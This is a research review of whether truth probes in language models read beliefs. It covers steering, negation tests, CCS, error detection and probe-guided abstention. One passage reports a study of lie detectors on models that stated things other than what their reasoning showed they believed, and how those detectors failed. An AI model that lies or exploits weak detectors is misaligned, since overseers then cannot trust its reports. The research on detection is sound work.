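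In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, one model never answered truthfully in rival contexts, although a probe could read the truth perfectly. Steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at any of the strengths in the main test. The model may not use that direction, but the steering steps were small, at most 8.6% of the typical size of an activation, and another direction might have worked.

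An effect on the model's answers also needs to be compared with a control. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering along answer probes flipped more answers than steering at right angles to them, but steering at right angles still flipped a non-negligible number. It also matters which way the answers change. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that were important both to the truth probe and to Gemma's output, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the features influenced the answers but did not control whether they were honest.

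### What calling a readout a belief requires

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann examined the claim, often made by researchers, that truth probes read what a model believes. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b with Azaria and Mitchell's statements, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly when the training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement and 550 negated statements on another topic.

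The unsupervised CCS method did no better. Its probes satisfied the consistency requirement almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and some of the nonlinear ones had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

Anyone who believes a statement should reject its negation, so a readout that fails this test is a poor candidate for a belief. But passing isn't enough, because a probe can be consistent and wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* trained probes on both versions of each claim, and these probes could still, for example, accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and reject the reverse. For one of the two types of probe tested, 73% of the false BoolQ claims that two such probes both accepted were consistent errors of this kind.

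Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency can't single out truth, and Farquhar and colleagues proved this for CCS. A probe could satisfy the same consistency rule by tracking whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". Labels don't fully solve the problem, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed.

They don't conclude that language models lack beliefs. Tracking what is true may be a good way to predict words, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. A system trained only to predict words could therefore have beliefs, though some critics argue that it can't. In decision theory, beliefs are what an agent combines with its preferences to choose actions. On this view, a readout of belief would need to hold up across negations and contexts and help determine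 what the model does, and high accuracy on a set of labelled statements doesn't establish either.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models after verifying from their written reasoning that they believed something other than what they said. Two activation probes and a classifier based on log-probabilities had done better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie, but all three did much worse on these 13. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

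### Detecting errors without a claim about belief

A probe used to catch wrong answers only has to be accurate on new cases, whether or not the model believes or uses what the probe reads. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested pairs of models as checkers of the same claims. Going by the models' answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. With probes set to accept the same share of claims, this fell to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the whole improvement came from higher accuracy.

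Sadeghi and Becker found that a probe can also help decide when to steer a model towards abstaining. They steered three models either on every question or only on those that the probe flagged as unlikely to get a correct answer. For the same loss of correct answers, using the probe turned more of the uncertain errors into abstentions in all three models. Abstention rose by 29 points with the probe and 25 without it for LLaMA, by 25 and 12 for Qwen, and by 17 and 15 for Gemma.

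The host model's own output is still the right baseline for such uses. When Sadeghi and Becker flagged questions by the entropy of the first answer token instead of with a probe, the method met their preset standard in LLaMA, where the probe had failed, but not in Qwen, where the probe had passed. A detector that relies on a correlate of truth also works only while that correlation holds. In the study of paired models, a detector trained to find false claims that both models accept had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.
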